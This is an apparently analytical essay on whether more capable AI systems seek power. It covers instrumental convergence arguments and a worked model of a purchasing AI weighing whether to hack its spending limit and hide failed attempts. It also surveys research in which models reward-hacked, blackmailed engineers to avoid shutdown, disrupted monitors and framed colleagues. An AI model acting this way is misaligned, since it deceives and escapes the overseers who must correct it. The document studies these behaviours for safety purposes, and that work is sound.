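The most damaging objection seems to be that rearranging an agent's values does not show what the agent will do, because it acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a man who prefers robbery, but Thorstad does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would mean that most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but it would not make him any more likely to commit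 one.

The proportion of dangerous arrangements therefore matters only to the extent that an AI could easily have ended up with any of them. In an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, even though we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. The answer depends on how training produces goals, which the theorems leave out, and designers may still fail to avoid the dangerous ones.

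### What Tarsney's version can predict

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, and tries to state it in a form that doesn't depend on the details of Turner's model. He imagines an agent choosing between positions, each of which lets it bring about some range of probabilities over final outcomes. More power means a wider range. He then supposes we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, except that it isn't indifferent to everything. On this assumption, every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and no other pattern of preferences is ruled out.

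Under these assumptions, if one position lets an agent with random goals do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains an element of truth.

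But real choices usually involve giving something up, and then it may be unclear which position is more powerful. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, four suppliers want a contract and the company will draw lots. The purchasing system can choose one of two privileges. The first lets it strike out one supplier, which leaves each of the others with a one-in-three chance. The second lets it give one supplier three tickets while the others have one each, so that supplier has a one-in-two chance.

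A system that likes three of the suppliers and strongly wants to avoid the fourth should take the veto. The veto guarantees a supplier it likes, whereas the extra tickets would leave a one-in-six chance of getting the fourth. A system that wants one particular supplier and has no use for the rest should take the tickets, because they give it a one-in-two chance of getting that supplier, compared with one in three under the veto. Ranking one privilege as more powerful therefore would not predict both systems' choices. Tarsney proves more generally that, without further information about an agent's goals, no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict which position the agent is more likely to prefer.

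He makes an exception for agents that could get absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No rational agent of the kind he considers could do better by its own standards, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most such agents would find it tempting unless they could already expect very good results without it, or seeking it had serious drawbacks. But if AI systems operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting their behaviour. Which situation they are in depends partly on how capable they are.

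An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost power. The danger arises when agents want different things and are unwilling to give way.

Tarsney notes that real AI systems might predictably have values that make them reluctant to seek power, and he does not claim that their goals will be even close to random. He and Thorstad therefore agree more than it first appears, since both think that many predictions about power-seeking require information about goals. They differ more in how they treat our ignorance. Thorstad wants a strong argument before he accepts a strong claim about power-seeking. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would tend to seek power would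 be more than enough to worry about.

### Motives that count against power

Humans are a counterexample to the idea that capable planners generally seek as much power as they can. People make long-term plans, care about the future and understand what power is for, but Thorstad observes that very few of them try to gain total control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

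The example shows that an agent can satisfy most of the added premises and still have motives that outweigh the attractions of power. It is weaker evidence about what AI systems will do, because people's good behaviour depends partly on their circumstances, as Carlsmith notes. We teach children that crime is wrong, but we also make crime difficult, and we don't trust anyone with unlimited power. People also share a biology and usually an upbringing among other people, and an AI system might have nothing with a similar effect.

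Language models have learned a great deal about morality from human writing, and Thorstad thinks this might restrain them. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained that it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

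That answer shows that the model is able to recognise a terrible plan and say why it is terrible. Anyone who concludes from this that the model would never act on such a plan is inferring a motive from an ability, as the director did, though this time the conclusion is reassuring. Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation in the 2024 version, and says that those who expect a superintelligent system to lack moral motivation must argue for it.

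As Tarsney describes it, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that there is no intrinsic connection between how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants. People usually cite it as a reason for concern, because a very capable system need not care about human welfare. But if the thesis is true, high ability does not guarantee that a system will want power for its own sake either.

A system is misaligned if it has goals people would not want it to have, but how bad those goals are also matters. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but nobody needs to fear it. For the concern about catastrophe to apply, a system would have to place far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that the harm hardly mattered. A developer who admits that its training is imperfect is not admitting that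 it will produce such a system.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises a related objection to the argument that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks its supporters mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. In his experience, neat stories about how AI systems will behave often turn out to be wrong, especially when they concern how a model will generalise across millions of situations.

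One of the most important hidden assumptions, according to Amodei, is that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex than this and pick up many humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. He still accepts a more moderate version of the worry, in which models might acquire a tendency to seek power but won't inevitably do so.

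Critics of the essay replied that instrumental convergence never required a single goal, and they seem to be right. A system with twenty goals could use a bigger budget for all of them, so having many motives does not by itself make a system safe. It would help if some of those motives counted against seeking power, as Thorstad's respect for the law counts against robbing a bank. Amodei's evidence that models have humanlike motives makes this more plausible, although ambition is also a humanlike motive.

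Some critics also argued that the danger comes from facts about the world, not from the psychology of any particular system. If gaining control of more computers would make a project more likely to succeed, then any sufficiently strong search for ways to complete it will find that plan. On this view, the good behaviour of weaker systems is weak evidence about stronger ones, because the weaker systems' search is not yet strong enough to find it.

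A system that could seek power may not be searching for whatever would make success most likely. An AI programmer might be able to explain why taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing some software. But if its training has shaped it to write good code, rather than to maximise the probability that the code will exist, it may understand the explanation perfectly and go back to writing code. Similarly, people often fail to find a flaw in an argument for a drastic step and still feel no urge to take it.

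We don't know whether systems will stay like this as developers give them longer and harder projects. People make elaborate plans when a task demands it, as they did to reach the Moon, and an AI system given a comparable task might have to do the same. The critics add that even if one company builds a powerful system that doesn't seek power, another could build a stronger one that does. That may be a good reason to worry about competition between developers, but it is a prediction about the second company's system. It gives the director no reason to think his own purchasing system will try to take over the firm.

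## How greater ability can change what the same motives lead to

The director went well beyond his evidence, but the purchasing system's abilities can still affect what it will do. If Carlsmith's contractor Bob learns to hack, his employer's precautions may fail without the employer knowing. If Bob also gets better at avoiding detection, he has less to fear from stealing, so theft is more likely to be worth the risk to him even though he is no greedier than before.

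### What the agent compares

The last premise in the director's argument was that nothing in the system's motives outweighs the advantages of seeking power. Carlsmith analyses this by comparing two things an AI could do, namely its best plan for seeking power and its best plan that doesn't involve seeking power. He thinks the choice depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to succeed and on four attitudes:

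- ambition, or how much it values the power it would end up with
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- satisfaction, or how good it finds the best legitimate alternative

His example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to leave the country and live under another name. Her ambition is therefore how much she wants $10 million as a fugitive, which may be much less than she would want it at home. She would have to lie and steal, and she may hate doing both. If she fails, she might just not get into the system, or the police might arrest her. If she doesn't try, she keeps her job and salary, so her choice also depends on how happy she is with them.

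Her skill at hacking affects this decision mainly through her 50% chance of success. If a course in computer security raised that chance to 90%, she would have a stronger reason to steal. She still might not, because she might like her job or think stealing is wrong.

### A choice that changes while the motives stay the same

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the purchasing system is considering whether to break into the approvals software and raise its own spending limit. It breaks in if

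pS + (1 − p)F − C > N

p is the system's estimate of its chance of success. S is how much it values having the higher limit, F is how it values a failed attempt, C is how much it dislikes the steps involved, and N is how much it values continuing to buy within its limit. Carlsmith gives no formula. He assumes only that an AI gives more weight to outcomes it thinks more likely, not that it calculates expected values this exactly.

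Let S = 100, F = −50, C = 10 and N = 20. At first the system is a poor hacker, with p = 0.2. Breaking in is worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) − 10 = −30

This is less than 20, so the system stays within its limit. The developers then improve its programming skills, which raises p to 0.7 and changes nothing else. Breaking in is now worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) − 10 = 45

and the system breaks in. Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of success at which the choice changes:

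p > (N + C − F) / (S − F) = 80/150 ≈ 0.53

Now suppose the system objects much more strongly to breaking into company software, so that C = 60. The threshold rises to 130/150, or about 0.87. With p = 0.7, breaking in is worth only −5, so the same improvement in hacking doesn't change what the system does. If C were 80 or more, the system wouldn't break in even if it were certain to succeed.

Carlsmith notes that an AI running a company can't be averse to every kind of power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. A purchasing system averse to having leverage over suppliers, for example, would negotiate poorly. So developers shouldn't simply make C very large for anything that resembles seeking power.

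Greater ability can also change quantities other than p. Suppose the system rates getting caught at −100 and an unnoticed failure at 0. If the company catches half of its failed attempts, F is −50. If the system learns to hide its failed attempts so well that the company catches only one in ten, F rises to −10, even though the system minds getting caught exactly as much as before.

Some improvements have the opposite effect. If the system gets better at bargaining, it may be able to fill its largest orders without a higher limit, which makes honest work more attractive. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

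| Change | Chance of success needed | Choice when p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.53 | Breaks in |
| It objects strongly to breaking in (C = 60) | 0.87 | Stays within its limit |
| The company catches fewer failures (F = −10) | 0.36 | Breaks in |
| Honest bargaining works better (N = 50) | 0.73 | Stays within its limit |

Greater ability therefore does not always make power more tempting. An update that improved hacking, concealment and bargaining all at once could push the system toward seeking power or away from it, depending on how much each improved.

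### When success is almost certain

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a more everyday example. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because it would take enormous effort and they would probably fail. But most people would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They like money just as much in both cases. Circumstances make the money easy to get in this example, but ability can do the same. Starting the company would be much like crossing the street for someone talented enough to build it in an afternoon.

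People can also pick up the cheque without feeling guilty. If it belonged to a neighbour, many people would leave it where it was, however short the walk.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument that advanced AI will try to take over the world relies on something like the cheque. In much of the older literature, the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the AI could take over very easily and by many different methods. Success is almost certain, so the AI hardly needs to consider failure. With so many methods available, it can probably find one that it has no strong objection to. It would then have reason to take over even if it only slightly preferred the result to its best alternative.

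In the formula, p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, so the condition is roughly that S exceeds N. Suppose that success is worth only 21 to the AI, its best alternative is worth 20, and failure is still worth −50. Even if the AI has no objection to any of the steps, it needs a chance of success above 70/71, or nearly 99%, so it would take power if its chance were 99.9% but not if it were 90%. This is how, in an example from Bostrom, an AI tasked with making a single paperclip could take over the world to be more certain that it had made one.

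This conclusion might not hold, for several reasons. An AI might dislike having that much power, or the only world it could take over might be one it had ruined in the process. In either case S could be lower than N, and then no amount of skill would make the attempt worthwhile. Finding a method that avoids the AI's objections might also be harder than it sounds. Carlsmith thinks broad inhibitions against lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else developers would disapprove of might block most of the routes to takeover, if developers could reliably give an AI such inhibitions. But he doubts we should rely on this alone, and developers may not have that much control over what an AI objects to.

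It is also unclear whether any AI will be in such a strong position. Carlsmith finds this "disturbingly plausible" if AI progress is extremely fast, but far from obvious. Developers could already have used slightly weaker AIs to improve computer security, and could use them to monitor the stronger one. An AI's chance of success depends on its skill relative to the defences it faces, so an AI that is better at hacking may be no more tempted to seek power if security has also improved.

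If attempting a takeover has more than trivial downsides for an AI system, its incentive to try depends heavily on how likely it is to succeed. An evaluator who records only that the system "could break into the approvals software" leaves out that likelihood, because "could" might mean that it would succeed one time in five or almost every time.

### Has the disposition changed?

The purchasing system breaks in when its chance of success exceeds 0.53, both before and after the update. The update raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.7, so an evaluator who counts break-ins will see none from the old version and many from the new one. She might report that the update made the system more disposed to seek power. The disposition, understood as a function from incentives to attempts, is the same in both versions, but the new version faces different incentives because it is a better hacker.

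The evaluator could have discovered this before the update. If she had weakened the approvals software until the old version had a 70% chance of success, it would have broken in too. If the update had instead lowered C from 60 to 10, the two versions would have behaved differently even with the same 70% chance, and the disposition would have changed.

The earlier comparison of System A and System B assumed that easier software would not make either of them try more often. But a system that weighs its chances may try more often when they improve, so a modest gain in skill can have a large effect. In the worked example, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 20% to 70%. Because the old version never tries and the new one always does, the share of opportunities that end in a successful break-in rises from zero to 70%.

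To predict what a system will do, we therefore need to know both its abilities and its dispositions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports a similar result for milder traits, including introversion, risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Systems with similar abilities performed differently on tasks depending on these traits, and measuring the traits as well as the abilities improved predictions of performance. None of these traits is a disposition to seek power, though risk aversion is close to what Carlsmith calls failure aversion.

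The worked example also assumes that the system compares its options, which many current models may do only loosely or not at all. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found no general trend of more capable models responding more to incentives, though it found some evidence that they are more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

### What we can infer from ability

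The simplest link between ability and behaviour is that a system needs ability to succeed. If the purchasing system can't hack, persuade anyone or find another way to raise its limit, it won't manage to raise the limit itself, but it might still try. As Carlsmith points out, an AI's choice depends on what it believes about its own abilities. A clumsy system that thinks it is a brilliant hacker may make attempts that a more realistic one would not. Such attempts could still do damage, although they might also give the company an early warning.

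Greater ability can also change a system's incentives. If a system becomes better at hacking, hacking becomes a more attractive plan for it, provided that it prefers success to failure and the defences haven't improved too. But we would need to know more about its motives to conclude that it will now choose to hack. For the same reason, good behaviour from a weak system is limited evidence about how a stronger one will behave. A system that behaves well when misbehaviour has a 20% chance of success might start to misbehave at 53%, at 87% or never. A company that has seen a system behave well should therefore test it again after its skills improve substantially.

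A system's abilities can also be evidence of how it was trained, and that training may have shaped its motives too. If we meet a man who is extremely good at poker, we might guess that he enjoys gambling, because people who play that much usually do. We would be less confident if we learned that he was an actor who had studied the game for a part. Similarly, a system's skill at running long projects is some evidence that developers rewarded it for completing them, but what this implies about its motives depends on how they trained it.

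A man who came to enjoy gambling while learning poker would probably still enjoy gambling if he forgot the rules. Likewise, removing a system's hacking skills after training may leave in place any motives it acquired along with them.

These differences can help developers work out why a system has started to misbehave. Suppose the purchasing system begins breaking into the approvals software after an upgrade. If the developers only gave the same model better hacking tools, training can't have changed its motives, and a natural explanation is that it now has a better chance of success. If they retrained the model, its motives may have changed too. They could then compare the old and new versions in situations where both have the same chance of success and the same alternatives. If the new version still breaks in more often, its greater hacking ability probably doesn't fully explain the change.

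## How training gives or withholds a disposition to seek power

The developers who removed the purchasing system's hacking skills did not change its motives. To do that, they would need to know where the motives came from. A language model gets its first habits from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune it by training it to imitate a smaller set of chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

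Developers choose the texts, examples and scores used in these stages, but they can't write a motive into the model. Its motives are whatever results from fitting it to what they chose.

### What different scores encourage

Suppose the company scores its purchasing system by how far below the list price it buys. The company wants good components at a low total cost, and the discount is a proxy for this, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. A system trained on this score may learn to bargain well. It may also learn to favour suppliers who inflate their list prices or, if it can edit the price database, to inflate them itself. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. We should expect it wherever a system can do well on the proxy without serving the purpose. It need not involve power, since a system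 can buy from suppliers with inflated list prices without gaining control of anything.

Different motives can also lead a system to the same high score. Three versions of the purchasing system could behave identically throughout training with different aims. One aims to help the firm do well, another aims for high scores, and the third aims for a bigger budget and works hard because good purchasing managers tend to get one. Training on scores can't select among them, so which one the company gets depends on other things, such as which motives the pretrained model could most easily acquire. All three will do familiar work well, but they may act differently when the company cuts the purchasing budget, if training included nothing similar.

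Longer tasks can reward power directly. A system that negotiates a year of contracts may score higher if it raises its own spending limit in January. A simple model of reinforcement learning shows what affects the pressure to do this. Let p be the probability that the system raises its limit during a task, R₁ its average score when it does, and R₀ its average score when it doesn't. Its overall average is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. If each training step changes the log-odds of raising the limit, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to how much this improves the average, the change is proportional to

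p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

If power doesn't affect the score, the last factor is zero and so is the pressure. This is usually the case for maths problems, because a bigger budget doesn't make a wrong answer right. The system must also sometimes try the tactic. The pressure is about 250 times stronger when p is 0.5 than when it is 0.001, so a tactic that would raise the score a lot may never become common because the system hardly ever tries it. A more capable system might come across more such tactics, which is another way ability can affect motives.

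Developers can push in the other direction by taking points away when they catch the system raising its limit. Suppose that raising it adds 10 points, that the penalty is 50, and that the developers catch 90% of open attempts but only 5% of concealed ones. On average, an open attempt changes the score by

10 − 0.9 × 50 = −35

and a concealed one by

10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5

If the system ever tries a concealed attempt to raise the limit, training will encourage concealed attempts and discourage open ones. If it never does, the penalty might remove its inclination to raise the limit, or might only teach it not to do so in situations like these. Both results look the same on the training tasks. A system that has lost the inclination should also behave better in situations unlike those in training, but one that still has it may try again when it finds a new route or the monitoring looks weaker.

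### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves almost everywhere, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful or deceptive answers in contexts that had nothing to do with code.

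*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports the same effect in three models fine-tuned on narrow material about medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, giving eight answers per question. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

A further measurement helps to separate motive from ability. The researchers took pairs of prewritten answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and compared how likely each model was to produce them before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one in at least 49 of 50 pairs for every model, and in nine of ten further pairs. Because the answers were prewritten, the result doesn't depend on how well a model can compose one. However, the misaligned answers all came from the medical model, which may make the three models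 look more alike than they are.

These results show that training can change a model's inclinations without teaching it much, but they don't show a disposition to seek power. The percentages count misaligned answers of every kind, including ones that gain the model nothing, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a drug.

A model trained to give bad medical advice might learn only that, or it might learn to act like the sort of character who gives bad advice, since both fit the training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), researchers varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity as it read a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the effect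 of narrow training depends partly on what the model had already learned.

Some of this disposition comes from what people have written about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much of this writing a model was trained on. The unmodified model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test questions. With more text about misaligned AI, the figure rose to 51%, and with more text about well-behaved AI it fell to 9%. It is less clear how long such gains last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether they persist through the later training of leading models, and according to Jose and Stastny, they often do not.

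### When a model learns to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have similar effects. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with loopholes. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

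Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. For comparison, they gave models the same training with the loopholes closed. Two of their tests come close to power-seeking as Carlsmith defines it:

- In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to invent a violation.
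- In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that the company is about to install a system that could detect misalignment. It also has information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping this.

In one version of the experiment, the instructions hinted at the loopholes but asked the models not to use them. Most of the models that learned to cheat did worse on these two tests than the comparison models, though the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed. Among the worst runs, the smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 18% of trials and the larger one in 27%.

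In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from invented news articles, papers and blog posts. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat and framed the colleague in 15% to 65% of trials, depending on the run. The two GPT-OSS models read the same documents but didn't learn to cheat, although they did when the instructions contained hints. This is roughly what the simple model predicts for a tactic that a system hardly ever tries.

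Golechha and colleagues conclude that learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment only inconsistently. The Olmo models from those same runs gave misaligned answers to only 2% to 4% of the general questions that Betley and colleagues had used. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when trained with the loopholes closed, so cheating can't explain all of its bad behaviour.

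Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in another model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misalignment by averaging its scores on the two tests above with eight ratings of its conduct in longer conversations. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

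Jose and Stastny then tried inoculation prompting, the remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found most reliable. During training, the instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's experiment it ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. The tasks and scoring were the same and only the instructions differed, so a developer who knew just the model's actions and scores could not have predicted how it would behave elsewhere.

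One explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions acts like a dishonest character, which training then strengthens, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions. Golechha and colleagues found no benefit from giving permission. Their highest average rate of misalignment came from a prompt that asked the model to cheat, though in a later exchange they accepted that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

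Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to reward hacking before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its scores on their misalignment scale ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

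In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, an association the original model did not seem to have. After learning to cheat, this model judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can add a new association more easily than it can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

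### Whether the cheating models were seeking power

The model that frames a colleague by inventing a violation gains influence dishonestly, and the one that uses blackmail keeps people from overseeing it. Both actions are better evidence of a disposition to seek power than bad medical advice is. But the first model gains influence by expanding the trading programme, which also increases its returns, so a model that cared only about profit might invent the violation too. We could try to tell these motives apart by offering the model the same returns without the extra influence.

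Ability probably explains little of the difference. The comparison models did the same amount of training on the same kind of problem, and writing an email with a false accusation takes little skill. The cheating models had learned some programming tricks the others hadn't, but those would do little to help them frame a trader.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which two models trained with an added sentence pointing towards a loophole. They exploited the loophole nearly every time when the sentence was present and almost never when it was absent. They clearly still knew how to cheat without the sentence, but they had acquired only a narrow disposition to do so, like that of the model that played a rogue AI on request.

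Narrow dispositions can be hard to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a trigger appears. If the purchasing system learned during training that it could exceed its limit whenever a message called the order urgent, an evaluator who never used the word "urgent" would miss the problem.

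### Rewarding only correct answers

If training favours seeking power only when power helps a model earn reward, training on maths and coding should do little to make models more power-seeking. He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios, partly to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and strategically appearing aligned. Another model judges whether each response shows the behaviour.

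Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the scenarios to 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. After learning to imitate good examples, the model showed the behaviour in 25.0% of scenarios. The rate rose to 38.2% after it was trained to prefer some answers over others. During the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program could check, the rate reached 46.1% at step 200, fell to 22.4% by step 800, and ended at 11.8%. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% before preference training to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning.

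The final fall fits the idea that training on checked answers does little to reward a model for gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. But the lack of such a reward explains only why the rate didn't keep rising. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that it fell because later training may narrow the model's range of responses, making it less likely to write about such strategies even if whatever produced them is still there. The early rise is also hard to explain by a reward for power, since much of it came before this reinforcement learning began.

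The numbers are also rough. Each scenario accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, though on 88% at the end. The model's ability may also have changed, because this kind of training is meant to improve reasoning. If it did, the model became more able as it became less likely to describe power-seeking, which counts against the director's assumption that the two always rise together.

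The scenarios also invite the behaviour more than ordinary work does. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks whether it would consider subtle ways to manage them, including steps that people might not notice. A model that complies may just be answering the question. By contrast, *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) gave leading models realistic work as system administrators and estimated power-seeking rates of only 0 to about 5%.

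In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) shows how much the wording matters by adding a short passage after each scenario. The passage either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The table gives the share of responses that showed the behaviour, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model at different stages of training.

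| Model | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small, pretrained only | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Small, trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Small, trained for long reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Large, pretrained only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Large, trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Large, trained for long reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Within each row the model is the same, so ability can't explain the differences. Between rows, the later training made the models respond more strongly to both passages. This looks more like a stronger disposition to do as the prompt suggests than a change in the disposition to seek power. The larger trained models had slightly lower rates when discouraged, but Hoscilowicz advises against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. Every prompt pushed the model one way or the other, so the table doesn't show what it would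 do without that push.

### Training against the disposition

Anthropic has tried to remove a behaviour much closer to real power-seeking. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour and concluded that it mostly had not. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, so when the model could act by itself, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

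The first remedy tried was training on scenarios like those in the tests. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave lowered the average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing from 22% to only 15%. Adding explanations of why the misbehavior would be wrong lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this material lowered it to about 1%.

But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. This is what we would expect if the training had mostly removed the misbehavior seen in the tests rather than the disposition behind it. The training also made the tests less useful, because a low score no longer meant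 that the model would behave well elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a less direct method. They trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which is never tempted itself, gives thoughtful advice. This matched the improvement from the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader checks. The conversations are unlikely to have made the model worse at writing a threatening email, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the improvement. The tests involved avoiding shutdown and sabotaging rivals, so the result is also more directly relevant to power-seeking than most work on emergent misalignment.

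The researchers also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's intended character. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found that such gains often disappear. The later training in this case was aimed at making the model harmless, which may explain the difference.

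Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say the methods may work less well on more capable models, although Claude Opus 4.5 never did what these tests tempted it to do.

### A comparison that also measured ability

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check on ability. The OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A comparison model received the same amount of training without this change. The new model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points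 higher. It did significantly worse on three tests.

The better-behaved model also did at least as well on every test of ability. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on realistic software tasks. Its better behavior therefore did not come from a loss of ability.

Greater ability could still have helped in another way, because a better programmer has less reason to cheat, just as a purchasing system that bargains better has less need of a higher limit. But this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained another model by rewarding beneficial traits only in conversations about health. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0% on a test with impossible coding tasks, where skill helps little. Altogether, it improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

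Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the conversations alone might have caused the change. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, and found no significant improvement on the ten tests they compared, so the change seems to have come from what was rewarded. Refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9% for the model trained with the original reward, but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only answers in which neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests that used data from real use, which makes it less likely that it behaved well only because it recognised a test.

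Most of these tests concern honesty, cheating, health advice and following rules, and only a few concern blackmail or scheming. The results are evidence that training can improve a model's conduct broadly without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that training can remove a disposition to seek power, especially one that would appear only at much higher stakes.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested what happens when someone later tries to undo the training. They took one model with the beneficial training and one without it, and fine-tuned both to give bad medical advice, as in the research on emergent misalignment. On general alignment questions, scored from 0 to 1, the model without the beneficial training fell by 0.46, while the model with it fell by only 0.07. On one of the medical tests, the two models fell by nearly the same amount, 0.35 and 0.31.

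But the untreated model had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that training might entrench undesirable characters too. If the purchasing system learned to value a bigger budget during long reinforcement learning, a short round of corrective fine-tuning might not change that.

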